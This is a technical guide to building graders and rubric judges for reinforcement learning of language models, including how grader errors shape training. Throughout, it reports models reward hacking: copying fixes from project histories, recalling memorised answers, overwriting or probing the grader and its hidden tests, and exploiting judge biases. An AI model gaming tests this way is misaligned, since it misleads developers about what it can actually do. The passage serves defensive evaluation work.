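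Retrieving known fixes instead of working them out can account for much of a model's score. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites a review by Cursor, a maker of coding software, of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. An auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding models copying from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

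When a training environment has the same flaw, the policy learns to look for the fix. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) says that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through git logs. The post gives this figure second-hand, in one sentence, and links to what appears to be the original source, a write-up of reward hacking in MiMo by the model-evaluation company Vals AI. The figure doesn't measure how often a policy used the leaked information.

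Deleting the history is not enough if the policy can download the project again. Web access can also expose the answers to published benchmarks. NIST reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when the evaluator Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many such benchmarks.

A model may even have memorized the answer. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the release notes of the web framework Django. Some passes on SWE-Bench Pro may also depend on memory, leaks or lucky guesses. OpenAI's agent-assisted review called 27.4% of the tasks broken, yet the best models pass 80.3%, so at least 7.7% of all tasks must be broken ones that they pass. The review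 attributed only 4.1% to thin tests, the flaw that makes passing easier, so thin tests cannot explain all of these passes. Isolation cannot remove an answer from a model's memory, so the remedy is to write new tasks.

The policy may also be able to change the grader, if the two share a test file, a results file or an installed library. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite the program that tested them, and two of eight learned to do so during reinforcement learning. They also trained six models first on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six were cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. In another experiment, models tried and failed to overwrite the grader, went back to ordinary attempts, and later overwrote it. One of them, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems.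 An early phase of training without cheating is therefore weak evidence that the grader is safe.

Another risk of unit tests is that they normally run in the same process as the policy's code, which can then inspect or alter them as they run. MIRI cites a report by the evaluation group METR that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. It is safer to run the submitted code in a separate process that receives only the inputs, and to compare its outputs with the expected answers outside that process.

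### Checks to run before training

Five checks catch most of these faults before any training money is spent. Here they are for the median function:

| Check | Example | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A known good solution passes | The programmer's own function | A broken test, a wrong expected answer or a faulty setup |
| Bad and empty solutions fail | An empty file, a function that always returns 0, one that returns the mean | Thin coverage |
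| Different correct solutions pass | One that sorts the list, one that calls Python's statistics library, one that returns 2.0 instead of 2 | Tests tied to one method or format |
| The policy cannot reach the grader | A trial rollout that deletes the test files and searches the disk for the answers gains nothing | Tampering or leaks |
| High-scoring rollouts hold up when a person reads them | Fifty functions that passed | Shortcuts nobody predicted |

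The known good solution fails the tests surprisingly often, especially when a language model wrote them. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. Asking another model whether the new tests worked was no substitute for running them. Of that model's claims that a test blocked a wrong patch, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 31 of those were right.

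An easy way to make bad solutions is to damage a good output. Rajan tested the graders of 40 scientific tasks this way, by rescaling numbers, shuffling rows and deleting values. Thirty-five graders rejected everything clearly wrong, and four accepted outputs outside their stated precision. The last checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full marks to a table whose key results were missing. A model had already attacked these tasks without exposing any of the five faulty graders, so both methods are worth trying. For a bug-fixing task, the unchanged code is the natural empty solution, and it must fail.

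Someone can produce a different correct solution by solving the task from the prompt alone. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended such a blind solve to prove that a task no model can do is possible. It would also have exposed the hidden function name in the pylint task. For answer matching, harmless rewrites like Xin's produce hundreds of variants with almost no effort. Programming contests offer a larger supply, since they keep correct and incorrect entries from past contestants. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of the correct entries and rejected more than 90% of the incorrect ones. Such tests can still accept almost one in ten incorrect programs, and whether training can tolerate that depends on the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates together.

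Keeping the grader out of the policy's reach means starting it in a fresh container after the rollout ends, adding the tests only then, removing the project's history and cutting off the network. Random test data needs a seed the policy cannot read or guess. One of the wrong fixes Rajan found detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which hardening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the success rate.

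The rollouts to read should come from the policy that will be trained, or one very similar. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of graders that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for the task of finding counterexamples to false mathematical statements. An author with graduate training judged 177 outputs from trained models. The graders had accepted 101 of them, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. This is a good result for model-written graders, though with a sample of that size, the true share of acceptances that are wrong could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. If a reader checks 50 accepted rollouts and finds nothing wrong, the true share could still be as high as about 6%.

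A grader that passes all five checks may still need more work. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, and Rajan's attacker then found a way to pass 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the new version without solving them.

### Partial credit

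If a grader gives credit only when every test passes, eight failed attempts in a group all get the same score, and the policy learns nothing from them. Scoring each attempt by the share of tests it passes separates better failures from worse ones. OpenAI's documentation recommends a score that rises smoothly as answers improve, rather than a simple pass or fail.

The share of tests passed doesn't measure how much of the task was done. Suppose a bug-fixing task has two tests that must newly pass and 48 that must keep passing. A policy that changes nothing passes 48 of 50 and scores 0.96. A rollout that fixes the bug but breaks three other tests scores 0.94. If the other seven rollouts in the group changed nothing, GRPO gives the rollout that fixed the bug an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, which pushes the policy toward doing nothing.

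A better formula counts only the tests that must newly pass, and gives 0 if any other test breaks. The empty patch then scores 0, and a patch that passes one of the two new tests and breaks nothing scores 0.5. Tests that check the same behavior should also count as one, or the policy can get most of the score from the easiest part of the task.

Parts of an answer that are useless without each other shouldn't earn separate credit. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the model extracts a name and an email address, and the reward is the average of the two scores. An answer with the right name and the wrong address gets 0.5, even though a message sent to that address wouldn't reach the person. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward would give that answer 0.

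Nearly correct programs are harder to deal with. *Aletheia* includes wrong programs that each pass 70–90% of their tests. Suppose a group contains one correct program, one wrong program that passes 90% of the tests, and six that pass none. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the correct program's advantage is 1.85 and the wrong one's is 1.61, so training reinforces them almost equally. Multiplying partial scores by 0.3 while keeping 1 for a full pass changes the advantages to 2.55 and 0.34.

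This discount works only when the group contains a full pass. If one of eight rollouts passes half the tests and the others pass none, its advantage under GRPO is 2.65 whether its score is 0.5 or 0.15, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. Partial credit is therefore most useful early in training, when full passes are rare, and developers can switch to strict pass-or-fail grading once most groups contain a full pass.

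## Grading by rubric with an LLM judge

A rubric works like a test suite for prose, except that a language model checks each item. The rubric's author has to write questions the judge can answer reliably, then choose a rule for turning the answers into a reward.

### Writing the criteria

Suppose a language model must reply to a hotel guest who complains that building work next door kept them awake on the second night of a two-night stay. The prompt contains the complaint and the hotel's rule that it refunds any night lost to noise. The first step in writing a rubric is to show an experienced manager several replies of mixed quality and ask why some are better. The manager might answer, "The reply is professional, shows empathy and offers appropriate compensation."

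That would be a bad criterion. It asks three things at once, so the judge has to guess what to do with a reply that meets two of them. "Appropriate" depends on the hotel's rule, and "professional" could mean almost anything. When pressed, the manager explains that a professional reply gives a direct phone number and never blames the guest. The single criterion then becomes four:

| Criterion | Weight |
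|---|---|
| Does the reply offer to refund the second night? | 5 |
| Does the reply apologize for the noise? | 3 |
| Does the reply give a phone number the guest can call? | 2 |
| Does the reply blame the guest for the lost sleep? | −4 |

*From Structure to Validity*, a 2026 paper on generating and refining rubrics, requires that when a criterion is split, the new criteria cover the whole meaning of the original. Splitting matters because judges tend to give too much credit on compound criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that three stronger judges all refused. In 36% of them, the answer had met only part of a compound criterion.

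Each question should also contain whatever the judge needs to answer it. If the question is "Does the reply offer the correct refund?", the judge has to work out the correct refund for itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which the criterion states the right dose, about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The judge then only has to look for that dose in the answer.

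A rubric should include only criteria that the prompt justifies. If the prompt asks for exactly three bullet points about Paris, *Soft-SVeRL* counts "Is the response engaging?" as a spurious item. A criterion that every rollout meets is harmless but provides no training signal, since it adds the same amount to every reward in the group.

Criteria for errors are harder to write because the author has to anticipate what the policy will get wrong. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, removing the model-written error criteria made no difference to the trained policy's score. They suspect the model had guessed the wrong errors. The policy's own bad replies are a better source for these criteria.

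A criterion with a negative weight must also describe the error itself, such as "blames the guest". One of the example rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives a weight of −1 to a statement that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. A program that applied this criterion literally would penalize answers for avoiding the mistake.

Choosing exact weights for the criteria probably deserves less effort than wording them. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy scored 37.2% when the judge had those labels and 38.8% when it didn't.

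### Turning verdicts into a reward

For each criterion k, the judge returns gₖ = 1 if the statement holds for the reply and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts with this formula, where wₖ is the criterion's weight:

R = [ Σ(wₖ > 0) wₖgₖ + Σ(wₖ < 0) |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ|wₖ|

A reply earns points for meeting the positive criteria and for avoiding the errors, and dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1. In the hotel example the total is 14:

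| Reply | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Refund and phone number, no apology, no blame | 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 | 0.79 |
| Refund, apology and phone number, but blames the guest | 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 | 0.71 |
| Apology and phone number, no refund, no blame | 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 | 0.64 |
| Empty | 4 | 0.29 |
| Apology, but blames the guest | 3 | 0.21 |

A table like this is a good way to test weights. The second row outranks the third, so these weights rank insulting a guest but paying above politely refusing to pay. If the hotel manager disagrees with that ranking, the weights are wrong.

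The empty reply gets 0.29 because it avoids the error. This makes average rewards misleading, since a policy that writes nothing seems almost a third of the way to a perfect score. The formula in *MetaRubric* (2026) can correct this by subtracting the points for avoiding errors and dividing by the positive weights alone. The empty reply then scores 0 and the reply in the first row scores 7/10. But GRPO computes the same advantages from either formula, because the change shifts and rescales every reward in the group in the same way.

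The empty reply's rank above the last row does affect training. If the other seven replies in a group all apologize but blame the guest, training favors the empty one, just as scoring by the share of tests passed can favor an empty patch. One fix is a gate that awards the 4 points only if the reply meets at least one positive criterion. The empty reply then scores 0, while an apology scores 0.21 with blame and 0.50 without it. Mahmoud and colleagues' own rubrics had only positive weights, so their experiments don't show how often policies resort to empty replies.

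Gates also help when one criterion depends on another. Suppose the rubric also asks whether the reply says when the refund will arrive. A reply could earn those points by saying that refunds usually take five days, without offering one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) compares plain sums with gates and with a probabilistic method that accounts for such dependencies.

Contradictory criteria can cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that kept adding to its rubric during training and copied two existing criteria word for word with the sign reversed. Under the formula above, a criterion and its reversed copy together give every reply the same total.

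### One verdict per criterion or one overall score

A judge can also read the whole rubric and return a single score, or rate the answer from 1 to 10 with no rubric at all. Gunjal and colleagues compared the three approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. A stronger model wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with physicians' grading criteria, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice questions.

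Training worked best when the judge saw the rubric and gave one overall score. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, over the 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. Summing separate verdicts also beat the untrained model, but Gunjal and colleagues found the fixed weights in the sum brittle. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than using a rubric for each prompt.

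GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. The 7% figure for GPQA-Diamond is more trustworthy because that benchmark has an answer key.

*Soft-SVeRL* has a cleaner test, because a program measured the results. Its checklist method, called Soft-RLVR, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with explicit constraints, such as length limits and forbidden words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually of five to eight items. The judge saw the prompt, the answer and one question at a time, and replied yes or no. The reward was the share of yes verdicts. IFEval, the test set, has 541 prompts whose constraints a program can check:

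| Reward during training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% |
| 20-billion-parameter judge, one verdict on the whole answer | 80.8% |
| 20-billion-parameter judge, checklist | 84.2% |
| 120-billion-parameter judge, one verdict on the whole answer | 85.6% |
| 120-billion-parameter judge, checklist | 85.0% |
| The program's own verdicts | 88.9% |

The checklist helped the smaller judge by 3.4 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. *Soft-SVeRL* explains this as a trade-off between noise and bias. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4. If errors are independent, the average of K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K), so eight items lower the maximum to 1/32. In practice, a judge that misreads an answer probably gets several items wrong together, which reduces the benefit. Partial credit introduces bias because an answer that fails one of eight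 items still earns 7/8, even though it isn't fully correct. A strong judge has less noise to average away, so it gains less from the checklist.

The two studies seem to disagree about separate verdicts because their tasks differ. The constraints in *Soft-SVeRL* are independent and equally important, so a simple average suits them. In a medical answer, one missing warning may matter more than four correct details, and a judge that reads the whole rubric can take that into account.

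As a compromise, the judge can read the whole rubric in one call but return a verdict for each criterion. The usual objection is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges both ways on 5,003 human-labeled judgments, and the paper's main conclusions held in both setups.

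Separate verdicts also show where the judge is weak. In a test in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge caught 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Separate verdicts are therefore the safer default for a small or untested judge.

### Checking only the claim most likely to be wrong

A long factual answer may contain dozens of claims, and checking them all takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the critic, to pick out a claim that is likely to be wrong. An external verifier then checks only that claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the policy gets the reverse.

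In this method, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so one failure is enough to reject it without checking the rest. The critic has to find that failure, so it trains alongside the policy and adapts as the policy's mistakes change.

Wu and colleagues tested this on eight-sentence biographies. An 8-billion-parameter model got 65.3% of its facts right before training and 88.9% after training with RLAC. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used 438,949 checks, compared with RLAC's 76,800. RLAC scored higher because its biographies averaged fewer wrong facts (3.0, compared with 3.8), although they also had slightly fewer correct ones (24.3, compared with 25.1).

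On programming problems, RLAC's critic proposes a test that the code might fail. RLAC ran 192,000 tests, compared with 7.86 million for a method that rewarded passing the existing tests. RLAC's average score across several benchmarks was slightly higher, at 53.2 against 52.3.

The critic has to keep learning while the policy trains. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, freezing the critic raised accuracy slightly, from 81.7% to 82.5%, but reduced the average number of correct facts from 21.6 to 17.8, because the policy learned to avoid mistakes by writing less.

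RLAC also needs an accurate checker. For the biographies, the checker compared claims with Wikipedia. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one. The method therefore suits answers made up of checkable claims. It doesn't help decide whether a reply blames a guest, because a language model would still have to make that judgment.

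### Who writes the rubric, and what the judge sees

Rubrics written by experts take a lot of work to produce. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, and Chen and colleagues mention another benchmark that needed more than ten hours of expert time per task.

Having a model write the rubric is cheaper but risky. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by about 27%. The model-written rubrics focused on format and length and missed unstated requirements, such as whether a task was feasible. A poor rubric can be worse than none. In another study they cite, GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but 42.9% of the time with carelessly generated ones.

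A reference answer removes much of this risk. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In each case the judge gave one overall score:

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
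| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model's rubrics were about as useful as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from. The reference answer without a rubric accounted for 7.8 of the 12 points between the first row and the last. Much of the benefit of a good rubric may therefore come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer.

The model that writes the rubric matters too, at least with a weaker judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, with the smaller judge and 200 training steps, the trained policy scored 75.1% on IFEval using checklists written by the untrained policy, 82.4% using DeepSeek-R1's checklists, and 85.9% using the true list of constraints. Switching to the larger judge while keeping DeepSeek-R1's checklists added only 1.6 points. A sensible procedure is to have experts write answers to a sample of prompts, let a strong model draft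 rubrics from those answers, and ask the experts to correct the drafts.

The judge can also have material that the policy lacks. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the judge a source passage or a reference solution along with the rubric. The policy gets only the question, so it can't copy from that material. But the policy still needs enough information to do the task. If only the judge had the hotel's refund rule, training would reward lucky guesses.

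### Comparing answers in pairs

The judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a model wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys assessed them. Rankings based on the attorneys' choices between pairs had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.150 for rankings based on their rubric scores.

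That gap probably overstates the case against rubrics. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, points out that the prompts made the answers better or worse in every respect at once, which favors an overall comparison. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Nobody had first tested the rubrics on graded answers. The review also cites a study of US exams in which a judge that was given the rubric and compared answers did as well as ordinary rubric scoring.

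Pairwise comparison and rubrics can therefore work together. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has the judge compare rollouts on one criterion at a time, and rewards each rollout according to how often it wins. The judge only has to pick the better of two answers, not decide whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8. Win rates within a group average one half in expectation, however good the policy is. The policy therefore can't raise the average reward by exploiting the judge, but this also makes the average useless for tracking whether the policy is improving.

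The order and length of the answers can affect a pairwise judge's verdict. When testing its judge, *Open Rubric System* (2026) ran each comparison twice with the order swapped and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. For a group of eight rollouts, this takes 56 calls if every pair is compared, or 16 if each rollout is compared with one fixed answer.

### What the judge calls cost

Judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of judge calls. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, so this approach takes 120 calls per prompt, compared with 16 for an overall score. With the 512 rollouts per training step that DeepSeek-R1 used, it would take 3,840 calls per step.

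The price depends heavily on the judge. At the rates Rao and Callison-Burch report for their 5,003 judgments, those 3,840 verdicts would cost about $1.40 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $15.70 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which comes to about $420 and $4,700 over a run of 300 steps. Longer answers would cost more to judge.

Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, made all 5,003 judgments for six cents. In 19 of 27 comparisons, its accuracy did not differ significantly from the LLM judges'. Jev is therefore a plausible cheap judge, but it is a poor check on the LLM judges because they gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time when it was confidently wrong.

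There are other ways to reduce the number of judge requests. A program can check some criteria, such as whether the reply contains a phone number. The judge can also check several criteria in one request, and *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* puts up to four in each. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, use a statistical model of the kind that exam designers use. It estimates an answer's overall quality from the pattern of verdicts and selects which criteria to check, so the judge can skip the rest. They report results competitive with ordinary GRPO from fewer requests.

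### What atomic criteria miss

A reply to the hotel complaint can meet every criterion and still be bad, for instance if it offers the refund in the first paragraph and attaches impossible conditions in the last. Adding criteria helps only with faults someone has thought of. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even when the judge used in training was strong, judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

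Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed list of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the list doesn't track at all. The proof doesn't show that the quality people want from a particular task is of that kind, so it is a better argument against using one list for every task than against rubrics in general.

A judge that checks an answer piece by piece can also miss what the answer leaves out. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judges that split an answer into parts with judges that assessed it whole against a detailed rubric. On ASQA, a set of questions whose answers need several parts, all four judges tested were 7 to 16 points more accurate when they assessed the whole answer. Most of the difference came from partly supported answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, splitting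 the answer worked better. If completeness matters, the rubric should name each thing the answer must include, rather than ask the judge to check only what the answer contains.

Some qualities come in degrees, which a yes-or-no question can't capture. *Autorubric* recommends yes-or-no criteria where there is a defensible threshold and ordered levels where the gradations are meaningful. Ordered levels are noisier, though. With them, the paper's judge matched the human label exactly only 38–58% of the time, but came within one level 85–93% of the time.

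The last problem is that once training has gone well enough for most replies to meet all the criteria, they get the same score, and the rubric no longer separates excellent replies from adequate ones. Comparing the top-scoring replies in pairs can restore a useful signal, but it requires more judge calls.

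## How grader errors change what the model learns

Every kind of grader makes mistakes, so a developer has to know which mistakes seriously harm training. A grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. If a policy succeeds on 2% of its attempts, a grader that rejects every attempt is 98% accurate, but the policy learns nothing from it.

Rad and colleagues use two rates instead. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that a grader accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The difference between them is Youden's index, a statistic that comes from medical testing:

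J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin or accepts everything has a J of 0. J is negative if the grader accepts bad outputs more often than good ones.

### Why the sign of J matters

Suppose that a share p of the policy's rollouts on a prompt is bad and that every reward is 0 or 1. The mean reward is then

μ = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR = TPR − J × p

and the standard deviation is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by σ, so the average advantages are:

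- for a good rollout, (TPR − μ) / σ = J × p / σ
- for a bad rollout, (FPR − μ) / σ = −J × (1 − p) / σ

The gap between them is J / σ, assuming each group's mean and standard deviation equal their long-run values. This is only roughly true for groups of eight.

Rad and colleagues then model training as a competition among different ways of answering the prompt, in which those with above-average advantages take probability from the rest. In the simplest case, with one good way and one bad way, the bad share changes at the rate

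dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. If J is above 0, the bad share shrinks toward zero and the policy learns. At J = 0 it only drifts. If J is below 0, the bad share grows until the policy has unlearned the task. The last factor makes progress slow when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

In this model, every grader with a positive J leads to the same final result, and noise only affects how long training takes, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

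### When most rewarded answers are wrong

A TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 sound respectable, but on a hard task such a grader mostly rewards wrong answers. With a pass rate of 2%, 1,000 rollouts divide up like this:

| Rollouts | Number | Accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 18 | 2.45 |
| Wrong | 980 | 98 | −0.05 |

Wrong answers make up 98 of the 116 accepted rollouts, or about 84%. But J is still 0.8, and the average update is in the right direction. The accepted wrong answers get an advantage of 2.76 each and the 882 rejected wrong answers get −0.36 each, so their total advantage is slightly negative.

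The push is in the right direction only on average. About 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and in more than half of those the grader accepts at least one wrong answer. So in nearly half of all groups, the entire upward push goes to wrong answers. This does little harm if the wrong answers differ each time, because the pushes then cancel out.

### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the tests for each program and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. Afterward it solved:

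| J | TPR | FPR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The change of direction around J = 0 is clear, but the evidence that noise doesn't affect the final result is weaker. Every noisy run finished behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. They also switched off GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. According to their equations, with the penalty on, the policy settles at a point that depends on J, so noise does affect where training ends.

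Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found that training can tolerate random errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the clean run's 89.0, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost three points. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so at 20% the average gradient keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole groups.

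Some models tolerate fewer grader errors than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a math benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

Some results can make a noisy grader look better than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised a Qwen math model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on newer problems and in other model families. The model may have memorized the older test questions, or GRPO's limit on each update may have strengthened habits it already had. Either way, a Qwen model's gain on an old math benchmark is weak evidence that a noisy grader works. Of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's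 survey, 44 used a Qwen model.

### When errors favor one kind of wrong answer

Random errors are the easy case. Rad and colleagues' derivation assumes that the grader is equally likely to accept any bad output. Suppose instead that it gives too much credit to wrong answers that end by claiming to have double-checked the result. It accepts 95% of those, 90% of correct answers and about 8% of other wrong answers:

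| Rollouts | Number | Accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 18 | 2.45 |
| Wrong, with a claim of double-checking | 20 | 19 | 2.60 |
| Wrong, without one | 960 | 79 | −0.11 |

The overall FPR is still 98/980, or 0.1, and J is still 0.8. But the "double-checked" wrong answers now have a higher average advantage than the correct ones. A policy that produced only those wrong answers would earn an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for one that was always correct.

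This failure is hard to spot early on because accuracy rises before it falls. If each kind of answer's share grows at a rate proportional to its advantage, accuracy first climbs from 2% to about 39%, as correct answers and wrong answers that include a claim of double-checking displace the other wrong answers. It then falls toward zero. At the peak, most of the remaining wrong answers include that claim, so the FPR has risen to 0.9 and J has fallen to 0. The sign of J still shows whether accuracy is rising or falling at each moment, but J changes as the policy does.

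So besides having a positive J, the grader has to accept correct answers more often than any kind of wrong answer the policy can learn to produce.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding errors to a grader. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else, such as a keyword. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract long decimals, a task for which a program can always compute the right answer. Training without the added errors raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

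Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the grader accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, so nearly every rollout earned the same reward and learning stalled. When the grader accepted any answer that contained a certain word, final accuracy depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean grader.

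The difference came from the behavior that accompanied each word. Models put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal reasoning, but rewarding "python" taught them to write imitation code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this with conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to outputs containing the trigger. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded away.

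In another test, they halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers and so started with a higher J, but it produced worse models, probably because it trained them to overshoot or undershoot. This is direct evidence that the outcome can't be predicted from a grader's average error rates, although the task was simple and the errors were artificial.

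### Persistent errors in real data

Errors that occur naturally can also be systematic. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the claim that training tolerates bad data. An earlier study reported that a math model lost little when it was trained on reference answers that were all supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked those answers, which came from the model's own mistakes, and found that at least 16% were right. When they removed the right ones and trained on the rest, the model scored 8–10% lower than when trained on correct references.

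They found similar damage from human errors. They corrected 372 of the reference queries in a set of 600 database questions. Five models performed 5.7–12.1% better when trained on the corrected set than on the original.

If the reference answer is wrong, the grader always rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question even if the program that compares answers is flawless. The math model also already tended to give those wrong answers, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than on clean data. A method for correcting noisy rewards didn't close the gap, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

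By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no harm from weak unit tests, which also accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 Python tasks, using either the weak original tests (about three per task) or a set of about 100 extra ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps.

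These two results are consistent. A weak test suite accepts some wrong programs but normally accepts the correct ones too, so a wrong program can score as high as a correct one but not higher. The wrong programs Zhang found also looked like ordinary bugs rather than one trick that worked on every task. A larger model or a longer run might still find such a trick.

### Why judges make systematic errors

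An LLM judge's errors tend to depend on features of the text it reads. If it can't verify an answer, it relies on features that usually accompany good answers, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. A policy can learn to produce these without getting the answer right, and this has happened in training against weak judges. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which submitting a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o.

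Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

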